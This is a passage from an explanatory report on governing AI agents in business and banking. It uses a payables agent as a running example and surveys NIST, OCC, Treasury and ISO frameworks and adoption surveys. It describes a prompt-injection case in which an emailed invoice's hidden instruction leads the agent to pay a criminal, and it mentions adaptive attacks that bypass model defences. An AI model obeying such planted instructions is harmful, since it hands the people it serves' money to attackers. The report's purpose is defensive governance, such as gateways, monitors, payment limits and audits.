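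The post belongs to a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems from commercially available technology. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed the project in February. They named five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that systems can distinguish them from people
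- authorising them to use data and tools
- linking them to the users who delegate authority to them
- logging what they do
- tracking where their prompts and data come from

In an investigation of the forged invoice, the log would show that the agent paid the wrong account, and the record of data sources would show that the instruction came from an email and not from the clerk. A system could also check the source before sending a payment, for example by requiring approval whenever an account number comes from an email.

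Booth and colleagues left some of the hardest questions open. One is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Least privilege is easier to apply to the payables agent, which has a narrow job, than to a general office assistant. Another question is how to tie an agent's action to the person who authorised it. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. An employee might have permission to see each source but not the answer the agent assembles from them.

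The first phase covers agents inside organisations, where the owner controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help the manufacturer decide whether to trust a supplier's agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) had already listed delegated authority and scalable access control among the complex long-term questions about highly autonomous agents.

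The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference session notice, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). By mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. The centre still had to write a project description, and the planned final product, a practice guide, will come later. The manufacturer can already use the underlying standards, but it would need its vendor and bank to support them.

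### NIST's control overlays

The payment limit also needs controls unrelated to identity, such as secure logs and regular testing. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalogue of such controls. It covers human errors and natural disasters as well as attacks, so it is useful for accidents that ATLAS leaves out. NIST considers both a control's functionality (the strength of its mechanism) and its assurance (how much confidence the organisation can have in it). For the payables agent, functionality comes from the bank's limit and assurance from the test report.

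Many controls in SP 800-53 have blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to approve whichever actions the organisation specifies. The manufacturer could write "payments above $10,000" in the blank, which would make the director's decision part of a technical specification. If the blank is empty, an engineer has to guess the figure or find somebody with the authority to set it.

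NIST wrote AC-3(2) for approval by two people. If the agent prepares a payment and the clerk approves it, only one person has checked it. The manufacturer could accept the clerk's approval alone for payments up to $50,000 and require the controller's approval as well above that. Most companies with payment agents will also have to decide when one person's approval is enough, and it would be wasteful for each to work that out alone.

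A control overlay can provide a shared way to turn a governance requirement into technical controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, which announced the overlay project in August 2025, describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. Whoever writes an overlay starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection from the control catalogue. They then add or remove controls, set some of the values the controls leave open, and explain how the controls apply to one kind of system. NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI.

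| Planned overlay | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI (assistant or large language model) | A chatbot that answers employees' questions about unpaid bills |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that scores invoices for likely fraud |
| Using AI agent systems: single agent | The payables agent |
| Using AI agent systems: multi-agent | The payables agent working with a purchasing agent |
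| Security controls for AI developers | The firms that developed the model and built the agent |

Neither of the agent overlays has appeared. On 2 December 2026, more than 15 months after the announcement, the only draft overlay text on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST had released in January for discussion at a workshop. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October without adding an overlay.

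Until NIST publishes the single-agent overlay, the manufacturer or its vendor must choose controls from the full catalogue, which is a lot of work for a company without a security team. The overlay may help less with accidents than with attacks, because NIST intends the series to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent that correctly reads a disputed bill and pays it too early hasn't clearly violated any of these.

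### Designs that turn frameworks into software

Several research groups have tried to connect policies to running agents without waiting for NIST. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that implements the four functions of NIST's framework and uses Ken Huang's MAESTRO method for the Map function.

AAGATE's central component is a gateway through which every action outside the system must pass. An agent that wants to make a payment sends the gateway a request. The gateway checks it against lists of permitted actions and limits on their frequency, carries it out if the rules allow, and logs both the request and the response. The platform blocks other routes to the outside. A second agent, running on a different model or in a separate container, re-examines the first agent's planned actions. If it raises a critical alert, a "kill switch" cuts off the first agent's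 external connections, which would stop further payments but not recall any that the bank has already sent.

AAGATE uses a language model to translate written policies into machine-readable rules. This could save the manufacturer money on programmers, but the model might translate the $10,000 limit correctly and leave out the seven-day total. The test cases would catch this mistake if someone wrote them from the policy rather than from the translated rules.

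*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) organises its design around transparency, accountability and trustworthiness. Agents gain independence in stages as they prove reliable. Hard rules always block an action or send it to a person, while soft rules raise a warning that a language model can weigh against the context. One example is a hard rule that sends payments above a threshold to a person. A hard rule is the right choice here because comparing two numbers requires no judgement.

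Their example is an agent that writes emails. Its activity records show that a language model decides whether the condition for requesting approval has been met, and that the person who started the task is the approver. Both choices are reasonable for a routine email. For a payment, ordinary code should trigger the approval request, and someone other than the person who requested the payment should approve it.

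Tripathi and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania, concentrate on how rules combine. An action goes ahead only if every relevant rule allows it, including those on the user's role, the agent's tools, the type of data and any required approval. When agent *i* delegates an action *a* to agent *j*, the need for approval follows the rule

*H*<sub>i→j</sub>(*a*) = *H*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) ∨ *H*<sub>j</sub>(*a*),

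where *H* is true if approval is necessary and ∨ means "or". The payables agent therefore can't avoid the clerk by asking another agent to make the payment. A similar rule, *B*<sub>i→j</sub> ≤ *B*<sub>i</sub>, prevents the second agent from receiving a larger operating budget than the first. The manufacturer could apply the same inequality to payment limits. A purchasing agent with a limit of $50,000 would still have a limit of $10,000 when it acts for the payables agent.

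The researchers compared their system with one that relied on user roles and lists of permitted tools. Their system intervened in 94.8% of events that violated a policy. An intervention could be a refusal, a request for approval, a restriction or an instruction to save the work done so far. The system completed 86.9% of tasks and recorded all the required log fields for 98.6% of events.

The results are useful, but about one violation in 19 still went ahead. That figure covers many kinds of rule, so it doesn't show how often a simple payment limit would fail. The researchers also wrote the rules, test cases and measures of success themselves. Their sample code counts only refusals as interventions, but their text defines interventions differently, so anyone repeating the evaluation should check which definition the code uses.

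| Design | Built | Tested | Still proposed or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAGATE | An open-source prototype | The paper shows screenshots instead of measured results | Evidence that the monitors and the kill switch prevent harm |
| Three-pillar framework | An example email agent with activity records and an approval screen | No production trial or comparison with other designs | Trials with other types of agent; oversight of several agents together |
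| Policy algebra | Permission checks, security profiles and approvals in the main workflows | Interventions, completed tasks and log quality on the researchers' own cases | Tamper-proof log storage; formal verification of delegation; queues for approvals that take time |

The manufacturer would need some of the parts missing from the policy algebra, including a queue to hold approvals at night, when its clerk isn't working, and a log that an investigator can trust nobody has altered. Of the three designs, AAGATE's gateway is the easiest to borrow, since a vendor can route all payments through one checkpoint without adopting the rest of the platform.

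### Rules without enforcement, controls without an owner

The manufacturer could have a signed policy and a named owner and still lose $38,000 if the vendor has only written the payment limit into the agent's instructions. An auditor who read the policy and interviewed the controller would find nothing wrong. The failure would show up only when someone tried a payment of $10,000.01 and it went through.

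A rule can also change when it is turned into code. A rule in Cheng and colleagues' table of examples blocks agents from reading files that contain passwords or keys. Their simplified sample code for sensitive files instead requests human approval for the same action. Either version may be sensible, but a manager who had read only the table would believe that nobody could approve the action.

The opposite failure is a working control that nobody has the authority to set or change. Suppose the vendor's engineer chose a limit of $50,000 during installation because the software required a number. The limit works, but no one at the manufacturer has decided that the company could afford to lose $50,000. When the limit blocks an urgent bill for $60,000, the clerk calls the vendor, whose support desk raises the limit to $100,000. It stays there because nobody is responsible for lowering it.

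AAGATE's detailed responsibility tables show how easily such gaps arise. For each task, they list who does the work and who is accountable for it. Executives are accountable for the points at which a person must approve an action and for the kill switch's thresholds, but the tables assign the work of setting them to the Governing-Orchestrator Agent (GOA), the software that operates the switch. For configuring the gateway's permissions and rate limits, Huang, Lambros and colleagues list two responsible teams but no one who is accountable. A separate table does make the compliance team accountable for the lists of permitted tools.

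The manufacturer can guard against both failures by cross-referencing each policy and its setting. The policy would specify where the bank stores the limit and which test checks it. The record of the bank setting would list the policy, the controller and the date of the last change. An auditor could then trace a policy to its setting, or a setting to the person who chose it. For an urgent bill, the director could approve that one payment without changing the limit. If the limit has to rise for a few days, the bank should lower it automatically on an agreed date.

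## What do the frameworks ask of executives, boards and supervisors?

The finance director could set a sensible $10,000 payment limit only if the company had already decided how much money it was prepared to lose. Senior management has to make that decision, because engineers can't and the department that saves time by using the agent shouldn't make it alone. Senior management also has to decide how much authority agents get, who is accountable for their failures, and what information is reported back to it.

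### Decisions that stay at the top

Large banks have long had to write down how much risk they accept. In 2014, the OCC issued guidelines that set minimum standards for how certain large banks govern risk and how their boards oversee it. The proposal for these guidelines called for a written statement of "risk appetite" that included numerical limits as well as words. Banking Exchange's *OCC to raise large bank bar* describes risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that the board and management will assume to reach their objectives.

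Numbers matter in a risk appetite statement because words alone are hard to apply. In the statement for its own affairs, the OCC defines "low" as a cautious approach with limited tolerance for uncertain outcomes, which is too vague to set the limits on the payables agent's bank login. The manufacturer's board could say instead that fraud and errors in payments may cost at most $250,000 a year. Under the $40,000 daily cap, the agent could wrongly pay out up to $200,000 before the clerk's weekly review. One week of such losses would stay within the board's limit, but a second would bring the total to $400,000. The board could accept a higher limit, pay for daily reviews, or have the cap lowered to $25,000, so that two bad weeks would cost no more than $250,000.

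In late December 2025, the OCC proposed to apply the 2014 guidelines only to much larger banks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the proposal would raise the asset threshold by 1,300%, to fourteen times its current level, and welcomes the change because the OCC can interpret the standards almost as it likes. A smaller bank would have less paperwork, but its board would still need a figure.

Directors who want to insure the remaining losses may find that standard policies don't cover them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in these policies and a 978% increase in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The percentage doesn't show how many lawsuits there were, and the starting number may have been very low. The finding about gaps is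 more useful to a board, because the board can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment that an agent made with valid credentials.

Setting an agent's authority is similar to setting an employee's. Many companies keep a list of who may sign contracts and up to what amount, and the manufacturer's board could add agents to it. For example, the payables agent may pay known suppliers up to $10,000, but no agent may borrow money or change its own permissions. A department head is badly placed to set these limits because the department benefits from a more independent agent, while the whole company bears any loss.

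NIST's framework makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), but each company has to name the people. At the manufacturer, the controller answers for the payment limit and the finance director for the department. Someone else on the board should review the director's choice of limit, so that the director isn't judging their own decision. The vendor can repair the agent and pay damages, but it can't fill any of these positions because it doesn't answer to the manufacturer's owners. According to Banking Exchange, the proposed bank guidelines barred business units, independent risk managers and internal auditors from delegating their responsibilities to an outside party.

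### How a technical risk reaches the board

A board can't read test reports on every agent, so it usually learns about technical risks through a risk register, a list that gives each risk's likelihood, possible loss, planned response and owner. Witte (2026) explains in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* how registers of technology risks feed into an enterprise risk profile, which shows leaders the most important risks to the whole organisation. NIST published it on 22 October as a draft revision of SP 800-221. It covers information and communications technology in general and is for organisations of all sizes.

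The table follows one risk upwards at the manufacturer, which now also has a purchasing agent that orders parts. All the figures are invented.

| Document | Entry | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts department's risk register | The payables agent pays the wrong account. Likelihood: one in ten a year. Possible loss: $200,000. Response: payment limit and phone calls. Owner: the controller | Finance director |
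| Purchasing department's risk register | The purchasing agent orders from a false supplier. Likelihood: one in ten a year. Possible loss: $150,000. Response: list of approved suppliers. Owner: the head of purchasing | Head of operations |
| Company's risk register | Agents send money to the wrong people. Possible loss: $350,000 if both fail | Chief executive |
| Enterprise risk profile | Fraud and payment errors could exceed the board's limit of $250,000 | Board |

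Each department's loss is below the board's limit, so neither has a reason to report a problem. The problem appears only when someone adds the two entries. How serious it is depends on how likely both agents are to fail in the same year. That chance is one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but it could be as high as one in ten if both agents run on the same model and the same hidden instruction works on both. A register should therefore record which model each agent uses.

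An entry gets shorter at each step, and the board's version no longer mentions the phone calls the estimate depends on. If the clerk stops making them, the profile will look the same, so regular reports need to show whether the safeguards still work. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the OCC's framework for examiners, lists what a bank's internal reports may include: important uses of AI, their owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, customer compensation, concentrations, and audit and test results.

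For the manufacturer, this could be one page a quarter. It might list the vendor's switch to a new model in May, two payments the clerk released without phoning the supplier, and one failure in the last test, since repaired. It should also give the number of approvals and refusals. With 24 large payments a week, the clerk decides on about 312 a quarter. If the clerk refused none, the suppliers may all have been honest, or the clerk may have stopped checking. The board could ask for a test with planted false payments to find out which.

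The board should decide in advance which events it must hear about immediately rather than in the quarterly page, such as any loss above $25,000 or any use of the off switch.

### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors. In April 2026, US banking agencies updated their guidance on model risk management, which covers how banks test and oversee the models they use (OCC, 2026). The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The American Banker piece objected that this left bankers to resolve many questions about agents on their own.

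The OCC addressed these kinds of AI on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, a guide for its examiners with six pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
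| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; cybersecurity; privacy; data governance; compliance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Human oversight; governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover from it and keep critical business going | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
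| Assurance | What evidence there is that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

There are sixteen components, but the table has eighteen entries because human oversight and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars.

Under Purpose, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. It is easy to skip what the agent is not for. If the manufacturer had written that the payables agent does not delete supplier records, somebody might have noticed that its editing tool could delete them.

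The OCC uses two terms for human oversight that help show what a reviewer can achieve. With a human in the loop, a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. The OCC took this approach with the framework itself, which was prepared with the help of AI and then reviewed, edited and approved by a person. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The manufacturer's clerk is in the loop for payments above $10,000, but the clerk's weekly review of completed payments fits neither term.

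The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and most of its suggestions use "may" or "could". An examiner who found a payment agent without limits couldn't cite a breach of the framework, but could still ask whether the bank was operating safely and soundly, which the OCC requires with or without AI. Morrison Foerster points out that banks can now see what examiners may consider. Banks will probably prepare for those topics, so the framework could influence them even though it isn't binding.

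*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own material in September, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Rating agents by their possible consequences

The OCC's main principle is that a bank could tighten its controls as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The system's technical sophistication matters less than these consequences. High stakes may justify less autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent testing and better recovery arrangements.

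The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists nine factors that could inform the classification. The table applies them to two systems at an imaginary bank. The payables agent pays the bank's own suppliers under the manufacturer's limits, and a more advanced assistant summarises contracts for the bank's lawyers.

| Factor | Payables agent | Contract assistant |
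|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | Money leaves the bank | A lawyer reads a wrong summary |
| Reversibility | Low once a payment has gone | High; the lawyer can read the contract |
| Customer and financial impact | Up to $200,000 a week, with little effect on customers | Usually small, but large if nobody reads the contract |
| Autonomy | High for payments up to $10,000 | Low |
| Sensitivity of data | Suppliers' bank details | Confidential terms |
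| Explainability | The log shows actions but not always reasons | The lawyer can compare the summary with the contract |
| Provenance | Two outside firms | Two outside firms |
| Scope of permissions | Edits records and makes payments | Reads documents |
| Interdependencies | Mailbox, supplier database and payment system | Document store |

The payables agent belongs in a higher tier than the contract assistant, although its model is simpler. The contract assistant may handle more sensitive data, but that doesn't outweigh the payables agent's ability to make payments that the bank can't recall.

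A bank would be closer to the OCC's principle if it used the worst plausible outcome to set a minimum tier and let the other factors raise it. It shouldn't simply add up nine scores, because good scores for explainability and provenance could then hide that a single action is both expensive and irreversible. Once it had set the tier, the bank would choose controls to match, such as approval before payment, an independent test and a rehearsed shutdown.

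The OCC lists human oversight among the possible grounds for classification, which creates a difficulty. Suppose the bank puts the payables agent in a lower tier because a clerk approves large payments. A year later, a manager notices that agents in the lower tier don't need a clerk's approval and removes it. The agent's low rating now depends on a safeguard it no longer has. A bank can avoid this by rating each agent twice, once without counting its safeguards and once with them. The first rating determines which safeguards the agent must keep, and the second shows the board how much risk remains.

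The classification also has to be updated when the agent changes. Morrison Foerster describes assessments before deployment and after material changes. If the contract assistant gained a tool for sending signed contracts to customers, most of its column would be out of date.

### Does a bank need a separate appetite for AI risk?

The OCC says that banks don't have to define one, and it tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk because it sees AI as creating or changing risks that banks already manage, including operational, compliance and credit risk. This approach makes sense for most losses. A $38,000 payment to a criminal costs the same whether an agent or a clerk made it. If a bank set a separate allowance for AI, it could stay within both that allowance and the one for other fraud, yet still exceed its total fraud limit.

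A board can still choose to set an AI risk appetite, according to Morrison Foerster. The best reason would be a risk that no existing category captures well, such as dependence on one model supplier. If the same model handles payments, customer complaints and fraud alerts, its failure would appear as three moderate problems in three departments. The board could allow no more than two critical activities to depend on one model, without setting a separate figure for every loss involving AI.

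### The Treasury's framework for financial firms

The US Treasury released a Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework in February 2026. *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026) describes it as an adaptation of NIST's framework to the operations and regulation of financial institutions, with an emphasis on accountability, transparency and resilience. The Treasury framework keeps NIST's four functions but has 230 control objectives, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), a compliance software company. NIST's framework has 72 subcategories.

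A framework for financial firms can be more detailed because these firms share many laws, supervisors and types of transaction. NIST's reason for leaving procedures open therefore applies less to them. But 230 objectives are too many for a board to review one by one, so somebody has to summarise them.

The averages in Wolters Kluwer's own scoring method, which draws on the financial framework and the April guidance, can hide a serious weakness. The method rates eight layers of control in each of eleven bank functions from 1 to 5, then averages the 88 scores by layer and by function. An average below 2 counts as "Minimal" and one of at least 4.5 as "Critical". Suppose the payments function scores 1 on seven layers and 5 on the eighth, perhaps because nobody controls what its agents can access. Its average is (7 × 1 + 5) / 8 = 1.5, which is "Minimal". A director who receives only the averages,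 not the full grid, will miss the 5. The report to the board should therefore include the worst score in each function.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company that wants outside confirmation of how it manages AI can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that the certificate covers the company's AI management system. This is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which the company governs its AI, and the standard requires the company to keep improving it.

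The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. An auditor visiting the payables agent's vendor might look for the following evidence.

| Clause | Subject | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | A statement of which products and departments the management system covers |
| 5 | Leadership | An AI policy that top management has approved, with named responsibilities |
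| 6 | Planning | A risk assessment and reasons for the choice of controls |
| 7 | Support | Training records and up-to-date documents |
| 8 | Operation | Records showing that staff carried out the planned assessments and controls |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Internal audits and minutes of management reviews |
| 10 | Improvement | Records of what staff changed after something went wrong |

An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation compares its choices with this list and explains which controls it has left out. It must also assess any serious effects a system could have on individuals and society. Accredited bodies carry out the audits. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

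The auditor can find all of this in order without testing how the payables agent handles an invoice with hidden instructions. If the vendor passes its audit in March and switches models in May, the agent will have been paying bills with the new model for ten months by the next annual audit. That audit may check whether staff assessed the change, but it won't necessarily show whether the new model follows instructions in an email.

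The certificate also depends on the vendor's choices. The vendor may have excluded the payables product from the management system's scope. It may also have accepted a risk that the manufacturer would refuse, since ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts and law. Even a careful vendor's certificate doesn't cover what a customer does with the agent, such as connecting it to the finance director's bank login.

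Certification still has some value to the finance director because, unlike a vendor's brochure, it means an outsider has seen evidence of policies, internal audits and management reviews. The director should ask whether the certification's scope includes this agent and then request the security test report for the version on sale.

### How voluntary frameworks gain legal force

Contracts are the simplest way to make a voluntary framework binding. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. A clause that only requires the vendor to "follow the AI RMF" is probably too vague to enforce. The manufacturer could instead require a security test report under Measure 2.7 within 30 days of every model change, and keep the right to stop paying for the agent if the report doesn't arrive. A supplier that the agent failed to pay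 would usually have no remedy under this contract.

Legislators can also give companies a legal benefit for following a framework. Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, recognised NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, according to Dhiman. A company that raises this defence has to prove the facts that protect it from liability, so a policy that nobody had followed would be of little use. The dated test reports, minutes and approval records that an auditor would ask for could therefore become evidence in court.

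Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026. Companies that adopted either document to gain the original defence need to check the new law before relying on it. In January 2025, the federal government also rescinded a 2023 executive order that had promoted NIST's framework. The framework did not change, since it never depended on the order, but the legal reasons for following it can disappear much faster than a company can rebuild its procedures.

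Some laws, such as the EU AI Act, impose duties directly. The Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Dhiman warns that a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't substitute for conformity with the Act, because the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, while the Act regulates particular systems and the companies that supply or use them. A bank could reuse its risk assessments and logs for both, but would still have to show that its credit-scoring system met the Act's requirements.

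## Who uses the frameworks, and does using them reduce harm?

A company that claims to have adopted NIST's framework may have mentioned it once in a policy or paid an outsider to check its controls. The table separates four activities that people call adoption.

| Activity | At the manufacturer | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a framework | The AI policy names the AI RMF | Read the policy |
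| Mapping policies to it | A table matches the company's rules with NIST's subcategories | Look for subcategories without a rule |
| Building its controls | The bank holds the agent's payments above $10,000 | Try to pay $10,000.01 |
| Being audited against it | An independent auditor examines the policy, the bank setting and the test reports | Ask for the audit report and its scope |

The manufacturer could do the citing and mapping in a week without changing the payables agent, and it could build the payment limit without having heard of NIST. Citation figures are therefore weak evidence of how many agents have working controls, though citation is the easiest of the four to ask about in a survey.

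### What executives report

The best survey of executives is by the consulting firm McKinsey and the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They polled business leaders in several regions and industries in 2024 and 2025, though none in China, and asked, among other things, which regulations and standards influenced their organisation's decisions on responsible AI. In 2025, 33% named NIST's AI RMF and 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The EU's data protection law came first with 60%, followed by the EU AI Act with 43%. Only 12% reported no influence.

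Saying that a framework was influential is even weaker evidence of use than citing it. A leader who once read a summary of the AI RMF could truthfully select it, so the 33% probably overstates serious use. The figure could also leave out some serious use, because a chief executive may not know which documents the security team works from. Both NIST's framework and the ISO standard were new options in the 2025 survey, so the figures can't show whether use is growing.

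The same survey suggests that written policies are far more common than complete programmes. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. The average maturity score was 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 3 means that all necessary practices are in place.

Companies' confidence in their controls can be a poor guide to the controls themselves. SecurityBrief UK reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations that had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents. Of these, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% enforced least privilege when they set agents up. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, which appears to cover the same survey, adds that 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over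 the past 30 days, which an auditor would probably ask for.

### The survey of 919 executives

Articles about agent security often repeat that only 21% of executives can see what their agents are doing. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* uses the figure for visibility while agents run, and credits it to a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* uses it for "complete visibility" into agents' permissions, tool use or data access, and credits it to a briefing by the consortium behind the AIUC-1 standard.

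Gravitee's announcement (2026) mentions 750 respondents and does not include the 21% figure. The 919 matches the sample size of another survey, Dynatrace's *The Pulse of Agentic AI 2026* (2026). Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, paid for that survey. The respondents were senior leaders responsible for agents at companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, and they answered in November and December 2025. The description of the sample has a small flaw, because the regional counts add up to 948 instead of 919.

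In Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, 42% of respondents said limited real-time visibility was holding agents back. The other 58% may also have lacked full visibility but had bigger problems, such as security and compliance, which 52% named. Somebody may have confused the two surveys, or Gravitee's full report may cover more people than its announcement. The 42% is the safer figure to quote because its question, sample and sponsor are known.

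### What developers disclose

The best evidence on developers comes from what they publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the technical and safety features of 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with developers. Most of the researchers work at universities, and none work for a company that sells agents.

The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents studied had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own. Buyers of the other 26 would have to ask the developer whether anyone had tested the complete system, even if they had documents about the underlying model.

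The AI Agent Index measures what developers disclose, so it cannot show for certain what they do privately. A developer that publishes nothing may still test its agent thoroughly and follow a framework. The index's researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

Model developers also disclose little. Stanford HAI compared seven leading models from 2025 and found that only one, Claude Opus 4.5, had reported results on more than two of nine common benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. It notes that developers test their models internally but rarely report results in a form that outsiders can compare. The average score on a separate index of developer transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025.

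### Who answered NIST's questions

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an analysis for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies to NIST's questions about agent security. They list about 70 filers, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, security companies such as CrowdStrike, universities, think tanks and one state regulator. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank on the list that filed in its own name. Roughly two-thirds of the filers sell technology or consulting services, or represent companies that do.

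They cited ISO/IEC 42001 as well as documents from NIST, MITRE and OWASP. Their most common position was that NIST should extend its existing documents to agents and not create a new framework. The most frequent requests were for:

- a profile or control overlay specifically for agents
- a layer of fixed rules outside the model
- separate identities for agents, with narrow credentials
- least privilege for tools, software connections and code
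- monitoring while agents run, with a way to undo their actions
- human oversight in proportion to the risk
- standard methods of evaluation

The request for fixed rules reflects a widespread doubt that models can resist attacks on their own. Two think tanks cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90% of the time.

These requests are good evidence of what experienced users find missing, but the respondents do not represent all users. A company had to know about NIST's notice, understand its technical questions and spare someone to write a reply. Companies that find the frameworks too difficult, or have never heard of them, were the least likely to respond.

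Many filers also had a product to promote. Okta, which sells identity management, asked NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". This may be good advice, but a count of such filings partly measures how many identity vendors chose to file. Wallsten and Oh Lam think the industry is too fragmented for one company's preferences to shape the whole framework. They are more worried that NIST will choose one company's design for agent identity, and that every competitor will then have to make its products work with that design.

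### Two figures without a traceable source

*NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2026), an online reference entry, states that 78% of large enterprises "implementing AI solutions" cite NIST's framework, but it gives no survey, sample or date. Unless someone produces its source, the figure is not usable as evidence.

The claim that 40 to 60% of the Fortune 500 have adopted the framework can be traced further but is no better supported. Longterm Wiki's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* gives this range in one passage for companies that "reference" the framework and in another for "adoption". It credits unnamed industry surveys and a web page by the security vendor SentinelOne. A survey would normally produce one estimate with a margin of error, but this range runs from 200 to 300 companies. The entry also gets easily checked facts wrong. In February 2026, it still listed the 2023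 executive order on AI as active, a year after the government had rescinded it, and it gave the wrong bill number for Colorado's AI Act.

By replacing "reference" with "adoption", the wiki makes a mention in a document sound like a working programme. The range could still be right by luck, since large American companies may well use an American framework more often than the international sample in the AI Index survey.

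### Does using a framework reduce harm?

In the AI Index survey, 25% of executives credited responsible AI policies with a decrease in incidents in 2025, up from 17% a year earlier. However, they were judging their own policies, and the question covered policies whether or not they drew on a framework.

Other answers in the survey are less encouraging. The share of organisations that reported an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their incident response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. So few organisations had an incident that some of these changes may be due to chance.

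Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large long-term studies compare incident rates between organisations that use technically specific frameworks and those that rely on broader governance. This admission is more credible because Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI and so has a commercial reason to say that structured security controls work. Virtue AI has published a case study of such controls at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, but a study of one company can't show what would have happened there without them.

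Koyejo expects specific controls to help, by analogy with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Koyejo says this kind of control reduced break-ins in ways that general policy commitments could not. The analogy supports using a specific control, such as the bank's payment limit, more than it supports any document that recommends one.

Longterm Wiki cites an analysis of 133 incidents from 2025 as showing that NIST's framework, combined with controls aligned to ISO/IEC 42001, can provide "100% classification coverage", meaning that every incident fitted a category. Classification does not by itself prevent losses. The manufacturer would still have lost $38,000 if it had filed the forged invoice under the correct code. Longterm Wiki acknowledges that evidence of actual risk reduction is minimal.

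Comparing incident rates across existing surveys can't show whether using the frameworks reduces harm, because the surveys count different things. The table includes two Cloud Security Alliance surveys, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The date of Gravitee's survey comes from CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026).

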